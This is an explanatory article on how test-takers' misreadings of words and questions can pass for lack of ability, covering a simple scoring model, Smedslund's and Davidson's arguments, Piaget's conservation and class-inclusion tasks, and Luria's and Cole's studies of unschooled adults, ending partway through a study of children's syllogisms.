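# Misunderstood terminology in testing: how differences in vocabulary between testers and test-takers distort results

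## How a misunderstood word can pass for a lack of ability

People use tests to draw conclusions about whoever takes them, such as how well a child reasons or whether an AI system can write working software. These conclusions depend on the test-taker understanding the questions as the tester meant them. A test-taker who understands them differently still gets a score, and the score doesn't show that there was a misunderstanding.

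*Construct Relevant or Irrelevant?* (Avenia-Tapper and Llosa, 2015), an article on science tests for pupils who are still learning English, gives the example of a mathematics word problem that mentions a refrigerator. Suppose the problem gives the refrigerator's price and a discount, and one pupil can work out discounts but does not know the word "refrigerator". The pupil guesses that it means some kind of fee, adds it where it does not belong, and gets the answer wrong. The teacher who marks the test sees a wrong answer to a question about discounts.

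In testing research, the construct is the ability, trait or opinion that a tester wants to measure, in this case skill with mathematical word problems. The intended reading is the meaning the tester had in mind for a word or question. Knowing the word "refrigerator" is not part of the construct, so if it affects pupils' marks, it produces construct-irrelevant variance, which means differences in scores caused by something other than the construct. It can also be a confound, a second factor that varies along with the one under study and could explain the same result. If pupils who arrived in the country last year do worse on the item than their classmates, their arithmetic may be weaker, but they probably also know fewer household words, and either could explain the gap. Psychologists also distinguish competence, which is what a test-taker can do under good conditions, from performance, which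 is what the test-taker does on a given test. The pupil in the example has the competence to solve the problem but doesn't show it on this test.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Avenia-Tapper and Llosa imagine a science test with an item on the life cycle of the frog. Country children, who have played in more ponds, do better on the item than city children with similar overall scores. This doesn't make the item unfair, because the tester wanted to find out who knows about frogs, and the country children know more. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), gives a harder case. The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics in the United States counted mathematical knowledge and skill in communicating mathematical ideas as parts of a broader construct, "mathematical power", though the communication skill might look irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge.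 People who test English learners still disagree about how much of a school subject's language belongs to the subject itself.

### Unknown words, other meanings, unstated assumptions

The pupil with the refrigerator did not know a word. This is probably the easiest kind of mismatch to catch, because the test-taker often notices the gap and can ask about it if given the chance.

A misunderstanding is harder to notice when the test-taker knows the word but gives it another meaning, because the question then makes sense to both sides. Even "if" can be misunderstood this way. In the selection task, a standard experiment on reasoning, the tester lays out four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4. Every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The test-taker must turn over as few cards as possible to check the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other.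 Only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule, so the right choice is E and 4. Many college students choose E and 5.

Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, points to how people use "if" outside the laboratory. Suppose a cheat at cards tells a partner that any card with a certain scratch on its back is an ace. The partner will gather that every ace has the scratch, because the tip would be of little use otherwise. This is conversational inference, in which listeners work out what a speaker means from the context and from the assumption that the remark is relevant. A student who likewise takes the experimenter's rule to run in both directions has a good reason to turn over the 5.

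That explains only part of the error, though. If the rule applies in both directions, an odd number behind the C would break it, and so would a vowel behind the 4, which means the student should turn over all four cards. Ludwig has to cite inattention to explain why so many students don't turn over the 4. A misreading and a lapse in reasoning can both contribute to one wrong answer, so a tester who finds a misreading should not rule out the other.

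Sometimes the test-taker understands the words, but the tester hasn't fully explained the task. Suppose a tester presents the argument "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; therefore, penguins can fly" and asks whether the conclusion is correct. One person says yes because it follows from the premises, and another says no because penguins cannot fly. A logician would mark the second answer wrong, even though the tester never specified whether to judge the logic or the facts.

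*How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, a study of arguments in which logic and everyday belief conflict, found that a subtle change to the instructions strongly improved accuracy in people with and without training in logic. The study also speculates that the few who succeed under the usual instructions are unusually good at understanding what the experimenter means. If that is right, the usual version of the task measures a social skill at least as much as a logical one. *The empirical study of norms is just what we are missing* similarly argues that counting how many syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) people get "right" reveals little about their psychology when they and the experimenter understand the goal differently.

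### A simple model

A little arithmetic shows how large the effect can be. Let *u* be the chance that a test-taker takes the intended reading of an item. Let *a* be the chance of success given that reading, which stands for ability. Let *g* be the chance of earning the mark under some other reading, whether by luck or because the other reading happens to lead to the same answer. Then

chance of a right answer = *u·a* + (1 − *u*)*·g*

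Suppose two groups have the same ability, *a* = 0.8, and the same *g* = 0.1. In the first group, nearly everyone takes the intended reading, so *u* = 0.95. In the second, *u* = 0.70. The first group scores 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.765, or 76.5%. The second scores 0.70 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.59, or 59%. A reader of the results might well attribute the 17.5-point gap to a difference in ability, even though the groups are equally able.

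Now take a group in which everyone understands the item perfectly and ability is lower, with *u* = 1 and *a* = 0.59. It also scores 59%. Many other combinations give the same result:

| Chance of taking the intended reading (*u*) | Chance of success given that reading (*a*) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.59 | 59% |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 59% |
| 0.80 | 0.71 | 59% |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 59% |
| 0.54 | 1.00 | 59% |

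With *g* at 0.1, a score of 59% is compatible with any ability from 0.59 to 1. Because the score depends on both *u* and *a*, the score alone cannot determine either value.

Adding more questions of the same sort does not help either. If a hundred questions all use the same unfamiliar word, a pupil who misreads it once will probably misread it every time, so the extra questions only make the group's 59% more precise. Messick describes construct-irrelevant variance as *reliable* variance because, unlike random error, it does not average out.

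The formula also implies that a misread word lowers scores most on items that test-takers would otherwise have found easy. The gap between the two groups equals the difference in *u* multiplied by (*a* − *g*). When *a* is 0.8, the gap is 17.5 points. On a harder item, with *a* at 0.3, the same difference in understanding produces a gap of only 5 points.

If *g* is larger than *a*, misunderstanding raises the score. On a hard item with *a* = 0.2, for example, a common misreading might happen to lead to the answer on the marking sheet, so that *g* = 0.6. The group with *u* = 0.95 would then score 22%, while the group with *u* = 0.70 would score 32% and look more able because more of its members misunderstood the question.

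Messick calls the two directions construct-irrelevant difficulty and construct-irrelevant easiness. A history test written in needlessly hard prose would be an example of the first. Easiness arises when an item's format contains clues unrelated to the construct, or when the material is already familiar, as when a musician in a sight-reading test receives a piece they have practised for years.

People in experiments can also answer correctly without having the matching competence. The Norwegian psychologist Jan Smedslund describes a case in his chapter of *Respect for Thought* (2020), edited by Lindstad, Stänicke and Valsiner. In Geneva in 1957–58 he tried to teach young children the conservation of weight, the principle that, for example, a ball of clay weighs the same after someone flattens it. The children learned to answer the test questions correctly but did not understand what they had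 learned, as his colleagues there generally agreed.

The model leaves out a good deal. For example, a reading can be partly right. Also, *a* is the chance of success only among people who took the intended reading, and they may not be typical. If the pupils who know the word "refrigerator" also tend to be better at arithmetic, a tester who discards the results of everyone who misread the item will overestimate the group's ability.

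### Smedslund's circle

Smedslund argued in a 1970 article that the obvious remedy, finding *u* separately by checking whether test-takers understood the question, is circular. To judge whether people reason logically, a tester has to assume that they understood the question, but to judge whether they understood it, the tester has to assume that they reason logically.

For example, a test-taker might hear that every box weighs more than the crate, then deny that the crate is lighter than the boxes. This person may be unable to reverse a comparison, or may have taken "lighter" to mean paler. The tester can call the answer illogical only after ruling out the second possibility, and so asks whether a feather is lighter than a stone. But the reply shows what "lighter" means to the test-taker only if the test-taker reasons soundly from that meaning to the answer. Asking for a definition has the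 same problem, because a person can recite a definition and still fail to apply it.

The circle arises because understanding involves inference. Smedslund defines misunderstanding as a disagreement between two people about what means the same as an expression, follows from it, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it. *Is psychological science progressing?* defines understanding what something means as knowing what follows from it and what it follows from. On this account, a tester cannot test understanding and inference separately.

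Smedslund's solution is to always assume that the test-taker is logical and to attribute every error to misunderstanding. He reaches it by eliminating the alternatives. A tester who blames logic for some errors and understanding for others needs a criterion for choosing between them, and none is available because each can be judged only by assuming the other. A tester who always blames logic will end up calling people illogical for mistakes in a language they barely speak.

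Suppose a woman says that she is surprised and that she has experienced nothing unexpected. Smedslund notes that people would suspect she was lying, had not heard the question, was not paying attention, or was a recent immigrant who did not know one of the words. They would not conclude that surprise has nothing to do with the unexpected. Every test question rests on an indefinite number of background assumptions, such as that the test-taker heard the question and knows the words. When an answer is absurd enough, people naturally suspect that one of these assumptions is false.

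It is much less convincing as a rule for all errors. A pupil who writes that seven times eight is 54 would have to mean something unusual by "seven", "times" or "eight", and there is normally no sign of that. Smedslund concedes that mathematics teachers may find it more practical to treat such answers as wrong, though he regards this as a matter of convenience.

Kahneman and Tversky (1982), two psychologists known for their experiments on errors of judgment, acknowledged that an answer that seems to break a rule of logic or statistics may come from the subject misunderstanding the question or the investigator misinterpreting the answer, so calling it an error already involves assumptions about communication. But they thought a real fallacy could sometimes be told apart from a misunderstanding. In a 1983 article, which Smedslund discusses in Lindstad and colleagues' volume, they proposed explaining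 the problem to people afterwards and seeing how they responded. They expected most people who had committed a real fallacy to agree that the error was not trivial, that it was conceptual and not merely verbal, that they would probably have repeated it on similar problems, and that they should have known the answer or how to find it. People who had only misunderstood would reject all this and insist that they had known the answer all along.

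Smedslund objects that these signs depend on distinctions as unclear as the original one, such as what makes an error trivial or two problems similar. People may also say "I knew it all along" out of embarrassment. The signs can't settle an individual case, but if most people in an experiment readily admit to a conceptual mistake, it is harder to defend the claim that nearly all of them misread the question.

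### Charity and its limits

The philosopher W. V. Quine considered a similar problem in translation. He imagined a translator who faces a completely unknown language and has only the speakers' behaviour and what happens around them to go on. According to *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine concluded that such work can never yield one determinate and uniquely correct translation. But he also gave translators a maxim, writing in 1960 that assertions that seem startlingly false are "likely to turn on hidden differences of language". If a translator's dictionary has the villagers calmly agreeing that it is raining and not raining, the translator should suspect an error in the dictionary before doubting the villagers' reasoning.

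Quine's student Donald Davidson turned this advice into a requirement, the principle of charity. On his view, nobody can interpret a speaker without assuming that the speaker is largely rational and has largely true beliefs. The argument starts from the fact that beliefs come in clusters, which Ludwig illustrates with the belief that there is a gun in the desk drawer. To hold that belief, a person must also believe that guns fire bullets, that drawers open and have space inside them, that the desk is bigger than the drawer, and much else. If a person appeared to deny all of this, an interpreter would have no grounds for saying that the belief was about a gun or a drawer. An interpreter can therefore recognize a speaker's mistakes only against a background of things the speaker gets right.

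Charity, carried far enough, makes error impossible to detect. In the model above, it means fixing *a* at 1 and attributing every failure to *u*. A group that scores 59% then has perfect ability and a 54% chance of taking the intended reading, whatever the subject, so every examination becomes a vocabulary test. *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes*, a set of teaching notes from Georgetown University, shows how hard the assumption is to refute. If an interpreter cannot find a translation that makes most of what the speakers say true, Davidson suggests doubting that they are speaking a language, which means that no speaker could turn out to be mostly wrong.

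Stephen Stich and Christopher Cherniak object to the principle on different grounds. They deny that there is a fixed set of inferences every thinking being must accept, and they ask readers to imagine a people for whom the inferences we find hard are easy, and vice versa. If such people are possible, a tester cannot take any particular inference for granted. Ludwig doubts that the case is coherent, because someone who missed the simplest inferences involving a concept would not have the concept. He adds that even these people need not have massively inconsistent beliefs.

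Charity, as Ludwig defends it, requires only that a person's beliefs and actions be largely rational as a whole, which leaves room for individual blunders. Smedslund goes further and would have the tester presume sound logic behind each answer. For testing, the weaker assumption seems enough. If a pupil solves nineteen word problems and fails only the one about the refrigerator, the teacher has reason to suspect that the pupil misunderstood the word. But if the pupil fails fifteen of the twenty, and most of those are written in words the pupil uses correctly every day, the teacher has reason to suspect weak mathematics instead. Someone could still defend the pupil's logic by supposing fifteen private meanings, and strictly speaking no test result would refute this. But that requires a new supposition for each failure, while weak mathematics explains all fifteen.

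A misunderstood word is hardest to distinguish from a lack of ability when testers have only a single answer, and other evidence makes it easier. Testers can reword the question, which in the worked example should raise the second group from 59% to about 80% if the wording was at fault and leave it near 59% if ability was. They can also ask test-takers what they took the question to mean, or let them request clarification before they answer. Finally, they can compare people from different groups who do equally well on the other items, and look for an item on which one group does unexpectedly worse.

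## Children and the question "Which has more?"

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget used a test to find out whether children have a concept of number. The tester lays out two rows of counters, one red and one blue, with each red counter opposite a blue one, so the rows are equally long. The tester asks whether one row has more counters or both have the same number, and even young children usually say both have the same number. Then, while the child watches, the tester spreads out the counters in one row to make it longer, without adding or removing any, and asks the question again.

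An eight-year-old will normally say that the number is still the same, but most five-year-olds say that the longer row now has more. Piaget called the older child's understanding conservation of number. It is the counterpart of the conservation of weight that Smedslund tried to teach in Geneva. Psychologists have reproduced Piaget's result many times, and Gelman and Baillargeon (1983) write in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts* that nobody seriously questions it. They say most children pass at six or seven.

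Piaget concluded that the children who fail do not yet have a concept of number. As *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults* summarizes his account, preschool children judge a row by what they can see, such as its length, and only later understand that moving objects around does not change their number. In terms of the model in the previous section, Piaget attributed the low scores to low ability (*a*). His critics suspected a low *u*, because young children might be answering a question that the tester did not mean to ask.

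### What the child may take the question to mean

A child might think that "more" means "longer". The tester would not notice this at first, because the two rows start out equal in both length and number, so "the same" is correct under either meaning. The two meanings give different answers only after the tester spreads out one row. A child who has been judging length all along will then say that the longer row has more.

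Young children sometimes misunderstand comparative words such as "less". In a study published in 1968, Margaret Donaldson and George Balfour showed three- and four-year-olds two cardboard apple trees and asked which had less apples on it. The children mostly pointed to the tree with more, as if "less" and "more" meant the same thing.

Vocabulary doesn't seem to be the main obstacle in Piaget's test. *Cognitive Development* (Gelman, 1978) describes a study in which Holland and Palermo taught four- and five-year-olds to use "more" and "less" correctly. The teaching was fairly easy, but the children who learned the words were no better at conserving than those who did not.

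A child who knows the word may still misjudge what the adult wants. The adult has just made a show of moving the counters, so the child may infer that the next question is about the change in the row's length. Repeating the question could also mislead the child. *Is there an equal (amount of) juice?* (Baucal, Arcidiacono and Budjevac, 2012) gives the example of a parent who asks "Did you wash your hands?", hears "Yes", and asks again. The child understands that the parent didn't believe the first answer. A child who brings this experience to Piaget's test may change a correct answer because the tester seems to be rejecting it.

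Testers can remove one of these cues and keep the other, either by making the change look like an accident or by asking the question only once.

### The naughty teddy

In an experiment published in 1975, James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson gave 80 children aged four to six two versions of the test. In one, the adult deliberately rearranged the materials, as Piaget had done. In the other, the rearrangement was made to look accidental, with a "naughty teddy" escaping from its box and disarranging the materials while trying to spoil the game. *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* points out that the task had the same structure in both versions.

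Of the 80 children, 13 (16%) conserved when the change was deliberate and 50 (63%) did when the teddy made it. McGarrigle and Donaldson concluded that an adult's actions can lead children to think the adult means a different property from the one the question names, and that the traditional procedure may underestimate what children can do.

JoVE, a publisher of filmed laboratory procedures, describes a small repeat of the experiment with 20 children aged four to six. The tester used two rows of four counters and then two ten-inch strings, one of which ended up curved. Each child saw only one version, so none could carry over what they had learned from the other. Children answered correctly 12% of the time after a deliberate change and 62% of the time after an accidental one. With so few children, the close match to the 1975 figures is probably partly luck, but the difference between the two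 versions is large. Dockrell, Campbell and Neilson also found more correct answers after an accident when they repeated the experiment in *Conservation Accidents Revisited* (1980).

Critics have asked what the children who passed understood. With only four counters in each row, a child can see at a glance that there are four in each, both before and after the teddy moves them. The child could therefore pass without knowing that moving counters leaves their number unchanged. This limits what a pass can prove, especially since Gelman reports that young children's skill with number seems confined to sets of about two to five. But this shortcut does not explain the gap between the two versions, because the children who saw the adult move the counters could have used it too. It also does not apply to the tasks with string, because a string's length cannot be counted that way.

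The teddy might also raise scores by distracting children. A child who watches the bear and then has to put it back in its box may pay little attention to the counters and repeat the first answer. Because the number of counters in each row never changes, the first answer is always right, and the tester will record that the child conserves. This would be what Messick calls construct-irrelevant easiness, with a high *g* in place of a high *a*.

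To check for this, testers need trials on which "the same" is wrong. In a 1986 study, Chris Moore and Douglas Frye included trials that changed the number of counters. When an accident changed the number, the children still tended to say "the same". Some of the 50 children who passed in 1975 may therefore have passed without thinking about number, so the 63% is better read as an upper limit on how many understood. The Louisville laboratories that ran the small repeat for JoVE could not have detected the problem, because their rows and strings were always equal.

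Gelman's own "magic" experiments avoid this problem. The experimenter secretly altered a small set of objects, sometimes by adding or removing one and sometimes by changing the length of the row or the colour of an object. Children between two and a half and five then discovered the change. When an object had been added or removed, they said that the number had changed, and often that somebody must have taken or added something. When the length or colour had changed, they noticed but insisted that the number was the same. Repeating one answer would not have produced this pattern, and no adult had openly moved anything to mislead them.

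These children knew more about number than Piaget's test had revealed, but less than an eight-year-old knows. Gelman found that they reasoned well only about sets whose exact number they could work out, usually by counting. An older child who sees that every red counter has a blue partner can conclude that the rows will stay equal however far the tester spreads them, without knowing how many counters each row has.

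### Asking only once

Rose and Blank (1974) kept the adult's deliberate action but removed the first question. They asked six-year-olds to compare the rows only after the adult had changed them, and the children did better than when they had to answer twice.

Samuel and Bryant (1984) extended this to 252 children between about five and eight, using counters, modelling clay and liquid. ShortCutsTV's *Samuel & Bryant (1984)*, a leaflet for psychology students, describes their three conditions. Some children answered before and after the change, others answered only after it, and a third group judged the final arrangement without seeing the change. The children who saw the change and answered once generally did better than those who answered twice. They also did better than the third group, so they must have been using what they had seen before the change.

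The improvement from dropping the first question was small compared with the effect of age. The youngest children averaged 8.5 errors in 12 trials with two questions and 7.3 with one. The oldest children, who were three years older, averaged 1.7 and 1.3.

It is also unclear why one question is easier than two. Samuel and Bryant thought that children took the repeated question to mean that the tester wanted a different answer. Porpodas (1987) suggested instead that the extra talk interferes with children's memory of what they knew before the change. A study by Rybash, Roodin and Sullivan, which Gelman discusses, also gives some evidence that children fail the liquid version because they forget the original arrangement. If so, remembering that arrangement is an auxiliary task demand, something the test requires but is not meant to measure, and children who forget it can fail even though they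 understand the question.

Baucal and colleagues tried to find out which children the repeated question misleads. They tested 104 first-graders in Serbia, with an average age of seven years and eight months, on two tasks with juice. In the standard task, the experimenter poured the juice from one of two identical glasses into a taller, thinner one. In the modified task, the juice went into another glass of the same shape. Since nothing looked different, only the repeated question or some other social pressure could give a child a reason to change their answer.

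In the modified task, 58 of the 104 children changed their answer anyway, so the pressure is evidently real even at age seven. But of the 46 who kept their answer, 28 (61%) still failed the standard task, compared with 81% of those who had changed theirs. If being misled by repetition were the whole problem, nearly all of the 46 should have passed.

The comparison is imperfect. Repeating a question when nothing has visibly changed is odder than repeating it after the juice has risen to a new level, and 11 children who gave way in the modified task still passed the standard one. Performance on the two tasks was related only when children took the modified one first, which suggests that one confusing experience made them warier in the next. Other studies comparing one question with two have had mixed results. It seems safest to ask only once, as the experimenters did in *How Do Children Solve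 Aesop's Fable?*, without expecting this to eliminate most failures.

The ShortCutsTV leaflet cites brain recordings as further evidence that the failures are not just a product of the interview. Zhang and colleagues (2008) found that electrical activity in the brain during conservation problems differed between children who conserved and children who did not. This is weak evidence, since children who understood a question differently would presumably also show different brain activity.

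### More asters or more flowers?

Piaget's class-inclusion task tests whether children understand that a class is larger than any one part of it. The tester shows a picture of, say, five asters and two tulips and asks, "Are there more asters or more flowers?" Young children typically say there are more asters. Gelman and Baillargeon report that children do not truly understand the principle until nine or ten, well after they pass the test with counters.

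Politzer (2016), in *The class inclusion question*, argues that the word "flowers" misleads children. People rarely compare a thing with a group that includes it, so a child asked whether there are more asters or more flowers may reasonably take "flowers" to mean the other flowers, the tulips. Politzer tested this by asking 30 children aged about seven to point to groups in pictures. When the first request was for the whole class, such as the flowers, 27 children pointed to all of them. When the same request came just after a request for the asters, or for the larger group in another picture, 14 of the 30 pointed only to what was left.

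Children make the same kind of mistake when neither class includes the other. McGarrigle and colleagues showed five-year-olds two black cows, two white cows, three black horses and one white horse, and asked whether there were more black horses or more cows. Most got it wrong, and their explanations suggested that they had compared the black horses with the *black* cows. A failure to understand inclusion can't explain their mistake, because the question did not involve inclusion.

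Politzer then tried a clearer version of Piaget's question on children from about four and a half to eight. The child first pointed to each class in turn, for example the lions, the elephants and all the animals. The question then named all three. The share of correct answers rose at every age:

| Age | Usual question | Clarified question |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 52% |
| 6 | 6% | 56% |
| 7 | 19% | 97% |
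| 8 | 42% | 97% |

The result for seven-year-olds is hard to explain unless they misunderstood the usual question. The results for five- and six-year-olds are less clear, because a child who realized that the elephants were the smallest group and guessed between the other two answers would also be right about half the time. Word order mattered too. In a separate experiment with children of about six, just over half answered correctly when the name of the whole class came last or in the middle, but only 5 of 23 did when it came first. The clarified question always put it last, but Politzer points out that the usual question did too, so word order alone cannot explain the improvement.

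Politzer concludes that children can make this judgment three or four years earlier than psychologists had generally claimed. Even with the clarified wording, a large difference remains between six- and seven-year-olds. With the usual wording, part of the age difference may come from growing skill at interpretation, since children begin at about eight to notice ambiguity and to enjoy riddles that depend on it.

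Politzer also accepts that the usual question may be a fair test of something harder, as long as the tester asks children to justify their answers. Piaget wanted to know whether children understand that a class *must* be larger than one of its parts, whatever the picture shows. A seven-year-old can answer the clarified question correctly without understanding this, by counting four lions and six animals.

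## Sorting and syllogism tests given to unschooled adults

Psychologists have also given unschooled adults problems about classes and logical inference, and many answered much as young children do. The best-known examples come from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who led two expeditions to Central Asia in 1931 and 1932. In *The Making of Mind*, Luria explains that he wanted to see whether social change alters how people think as well as what they think about. Uzbekistan and Kirghizia suited his purpose because the government was collectivizing farms and opening schools there, so people with very different experience lived in the same region.

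Luria compared five groups. Women in remote villages and peasants who still farmed for themselves had no schooling and little contact with the new institutions. The other three groups were women on short courses for kindergarten teachers, collective-farm workers who had briefly attended school, and women who had entered a teachers' school after two or three years of study.

Luria worried that odd questions from strangers would perplex the villagers or make them suspicious, so his sessions began with long conversations, often in a tea house or around a campfire. The testers gradually introduced the tasks, which resembled riddles the villagers already knew. After each answer, the tester asked for reasons and argued back, often by mentioning another man who had answered differently.

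### The log and the white bears

Rakmat, a thirty-year-old peasant who could not read, looked at drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet. The tester wanted him to group the three tools and leave out the log. Rakmat said all four were alike and all had to be there, since sawing takes a saw and splitting takes a hatchet. The tester tried an easier example, three adults and a child, and said the child clearly didn't belong. Rakmat replied that the boy must stay, because the adults were working and he could fetch things for them. When the tester pointed out that the hammer, saw and hatchet were all tools, Rakmat answered, "Yes, but even if we have tools, we still need wood."

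People with only a year or two of schooling sorted as the tester intended. Given a camel, a sheep, a horse and a wagon, they left out the wagon because the others were animals.

Luria also used syllogisms. In one, the tester said that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. A 37-year-old villager said that there are different sorts of bears and that he had only seen a black one. The tester repeated the problem and asked what the words implied. The villager said, "We always speak only of what we see", and added that only someone who had been there could answer. A young Uzbek who was listening then volunteered that, from the tester's words, the bears must be white.

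Luria concluded that people learn to sort by abstract category from their culture, and from schooling in particular. In his view, the unschooled peasants reasoned well about things they knew but had not learned to use syllogisms to draw conclusions from words alone. He thought this could change quickly, since even brief schooling and work on a collective farm seemed to be enough.

### Another way to take the questions

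"Alike" and "belongs" can refer to things that people use together. In that sense, Rakmat was right to group the log with the tools. The tester could not correct him with the extra example of a boy among adults, because a boy who runs errands for the adults does belong with them.

Even the word "tool" meant something broader to some villagers than it did to Luria. He asked three other villagers whether a log was a tool, and they said yes, because people make handles and doors out of logs. One explained, "We call all the things we have need of 'tools.'" If Rakmat used the word the same way, hearing that the hammer, saw and hatchet were tools gave him no reason to exclude the log. Luria took this broad meaning as further evidence of concrete thinking, but it may have been an ordinary difference in vocabulary, and Smedslund's circle makes it hard to tell which.

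The question about the bears could sound like a request for testimony, because outside a classroom, someone who asks what colour the bears are in a distant place usually wants to know their colour. The villager said that a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear and told others about it could be believed. He seems to have been thinking about who would make a good witness, and he reasoned consistently that people who haven't seen a place can't speak about it, and he hadn't seen this one.

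Readers of Language Log's *One question, two answers, three interpretations* (2008) suggested that the villagers may also have been wary. One commented that when people in authority ask what sound like trick questions, it is safest to stick to what you have seen yourself. Another suggested that collective-farm members may have done better because they were more willing to cooperate with the Russians. These are guesses made more than seventy years later, but Luria's comparison can't rule them out, because his more educated groups also had more contact with Soviet institutions.

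Some of Luria's evidence is harder to explain this way. He asked people to repeat each syllogism before answering, and several could not. One turned "Precious metals do not rust" into a question about whether they rust. A person who takes a syllogism as a request for testimony should still be able to repeat it, although sentences that seem unconnected are harder to remember. The testers also asked what their own words implied, which told people fairly directly to reason from the words.

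The American psychologist Michael Cole interpreted the findings differently in his foreword to the 1976 English translation of Luria's book about the expeditions. Luria thought people were acquiring new modes of thought, but Cole was more inclined to think they were applying modes they already had to the unfamiliar setting of an experiment. By then he had spent years testing this idea in Liberia.

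### The Kpelle studies

*The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking* (Cole, Gay and colleagues, 1971) describes tests given to schooled and unschooled Kpelle, a people of Liberia who were mostly rice farmers at the time. The testers first checked which categories the Kpelle language already had. A Kpelle-speaking researcher asked elders questions such as "banana is a what?" and charted the language's words for things. Some classes overlapped. A banana, for example, is a "town thing" because it is food and a "forest thing" because it grows on a tree in the forest. But the language had plenty of general categories, and Cole and colleagues found broadly the same ones when they asked people which nouns could replace each other in sentences.

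*Culture and Thought* (Cole and Scribner, 1974) describes a study in which Sylvia Scribner asked Kpelle people to sort 25 familiar objects into groups of things that "go together". The objects were foods, clothes, cooking utensils, hunting tools and sewing supplies, and people could link them by use just as easily as by category. For example, someone who sews could sensibly group a needle, scissors and a shirt.

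High-school students almost always sorted by category. Two groups of adults who had never been to school, one with paid jobs and the other farming in a village on a road, mostly did too. Farmers in a village five hours' walk from the nearest road sorted by category much less often. These unschooled adults did at least as well as schoolchildren aged 10 to 14, which suggests that people can also learn this kind of sorting outside school.

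Schooling made a larger difference to how people explained their groups. High-school students named the category or a shared property, but 70% of the farmers in the remote village gave reasons such as "my sense told me to do it this way". A tester who judged abstract thinking by these explanations would rate the farmers lower than one who judged it by the groups themselves.

The test materials also affected how well people sorted. Irwin and McLaughlin (1970) gave Mano rice farmers, also in Liberia, cards showing triangles and squares, and bowls of rice that differed in bowl size, type of rice and whether the rice was polished. The farmers were worse than schoolchildren at finding a second way to sort the cards, but they re-sorted the rice about as well as the schoolchildren re-sorted the cards. Familiar materials don't always help, however. Zinacantecos in southern Mexico sometimes grouped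 flowers by colour less well than they grouped unfamiliar rods, because colour is irrelevant to how they make bouquets.

Different instructions also changed the results of memory tests. *Psychology Rocks' cross cultural memory* (2016) lists twenty objects that Cole used in several studies, five each of utensils, tools, foods and clothes. Unschooled people recalled about ten, and their recall improved little after the age of nine or ten. They also tended not to recall the objects by category, and some psychologists took this as a sign that they did not organize them that way in memory. But Scribner (1974) points out that unschooled adults did recall objects by category when Cole and his colleagues changed the cues or the instructions.

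A test by Cole and colleagues shows how strongly an unfamiliar task can affect performance. They used a metal box borrowed from an American laboratory. A button on one side produced a marble, a button on the other produced a ball bearing, and dropping the correct one into a hole in the middle released a prize. The testers taught each step separately and then watched whether people could combine them. Only 15% to 30% of each Kpelle group went straight to the solution, and many of the unschooled participants were visibly afraid of the machine.

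The testers then replaced the machine with two matchboxes, each containing a different key, and a locked box with candy inside. The logical steps were the same, but now 80% of unschooled adults and 70% of schoolchildren went straight to the solution. Further tests showed that the familiarity of the lock mattered little and that starting with matchboxes also helped American first graders. Coping with a strange machine was an auxiliary task demand, and most of the apparent difficulty disappeared when the testers removed it.

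### "But I was not there"

The Kpelle results on syllogisms are less favourable to the rival reading. Cole and colleagues first asked a group of elders to judge complete arguments, and the elders had little trouble. They accepted that if everyone in the town eats rice and the chief is in the town, the chief eats rice. They rejected the argument that if some animals in the bush are black deer, anyone who sees an animal there has seen a black deer.

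People did worse when the testers questioned them alone and asked them to draw the conclusion themselves. One unschooled adult was told that Spider and Black Deer, two characters from folk tales, always eat together and that Spider was eating. When asked whether Black Deer was eating, the adult objected, "But I was not there. How can I answer such a question?" After hearing the problem again, the adult answered correctly, but gave as the reason that black deer go about eating leaves all day.

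In one study of 30 unschooled adults and 30 high-school students, the adults answered 27% to 40% of the problems correctly, depending on the logical form, and the students 73% to 100%. A smaller study used yes-or-no questions, so guessing would give about 50%. Unschooled adults scored 65%, second and third graders 82%, and fourth to sixth graders 89%.

The students could also misread a question. In another experiment, the problems came in pairs. The first was about two characters who always did something together, and the second was an "or" problem: Flumo or Yakpalo is drinking cane juice; Flumo is not; what is Yakpalo drinking? The students answered only 17% of the "or" problems correctly, while the unschooled adults answered 50% correctly. Cole and colleagues suspect that the change from positive to negative wording misled the students, who paid more attention to the wording than the adults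 did.

In a different task, on learning concepts, the test-takers kept watching the tester's hands. The Kpelle college students who ran the sessions thought the test-takers may have mistaken the task for a familiar Kpelle game, in which one player goes away, comes back and has to guess from the others' behaviour who is holding a stone.

### How would a fool do it?

*How Would a Fool Do It?* (Shields, 2008) quotes Malcolm Gladwell's version of a well-known story, published in *The New Yorker* in December 2007. In this version, researchers asked Kpelle people to sort food, tools, containers and clothing, and the people paired things by use, such as a potato with the knife that cuts it. They said a wise man would do it this way. The frustrated researchers finally asked how a fool would do it, and the Kpelle sorted everything into the categories the researchers had wanted.

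The story comes from a 1975 survey of cross-cultural research by Joseph Glick, one of Cole's co-authors. Glick did not say how many people were asked the second question or how many answered it this way, so the anecdote can't show that unschooled sorters in general were holding back a skill they had. It does show that someone can know the tester's categories and think them a poor way to sort. Luria noticed something similar when villagers called a person who sorted by category "stupid", although he also found that they rarely accepted such a sorting even as a possibility.

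### Merds, bangas and birds with wheels

If people fail syllogisms because they answer from what they know, they should do better when they know nothing about the subject. *Merds That Laugh Don't Like Mushrooms* (Hawkins, Pea and colleagues, 1984) tested this with 40 four- and five-year-olds from private schools in Manhattan.

Each child heard 24 short problems. Eight were about made-up creatures. For example, if every banga is purple, and purple animals always sneeze at people, do bangas sneeze at people? Another eight agreed with what children know about the world, and the last eight contradicted it. For example, if birds can fly, and everything that can fly has wheels, do birds have wheels? The experimenter told all the children to pretend that everything in the stories was true. Four groups of ten heard the problems in different orders.

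| Order of problems | Made-up creatures | Contradicting knowledge | Agreeing with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up creatures first | 7.5 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| Contradictory problems first | 4.4 | 0.7 | 7.2 |
| Agreeing problems first | 5.7 | 0.5 | 7.8 |
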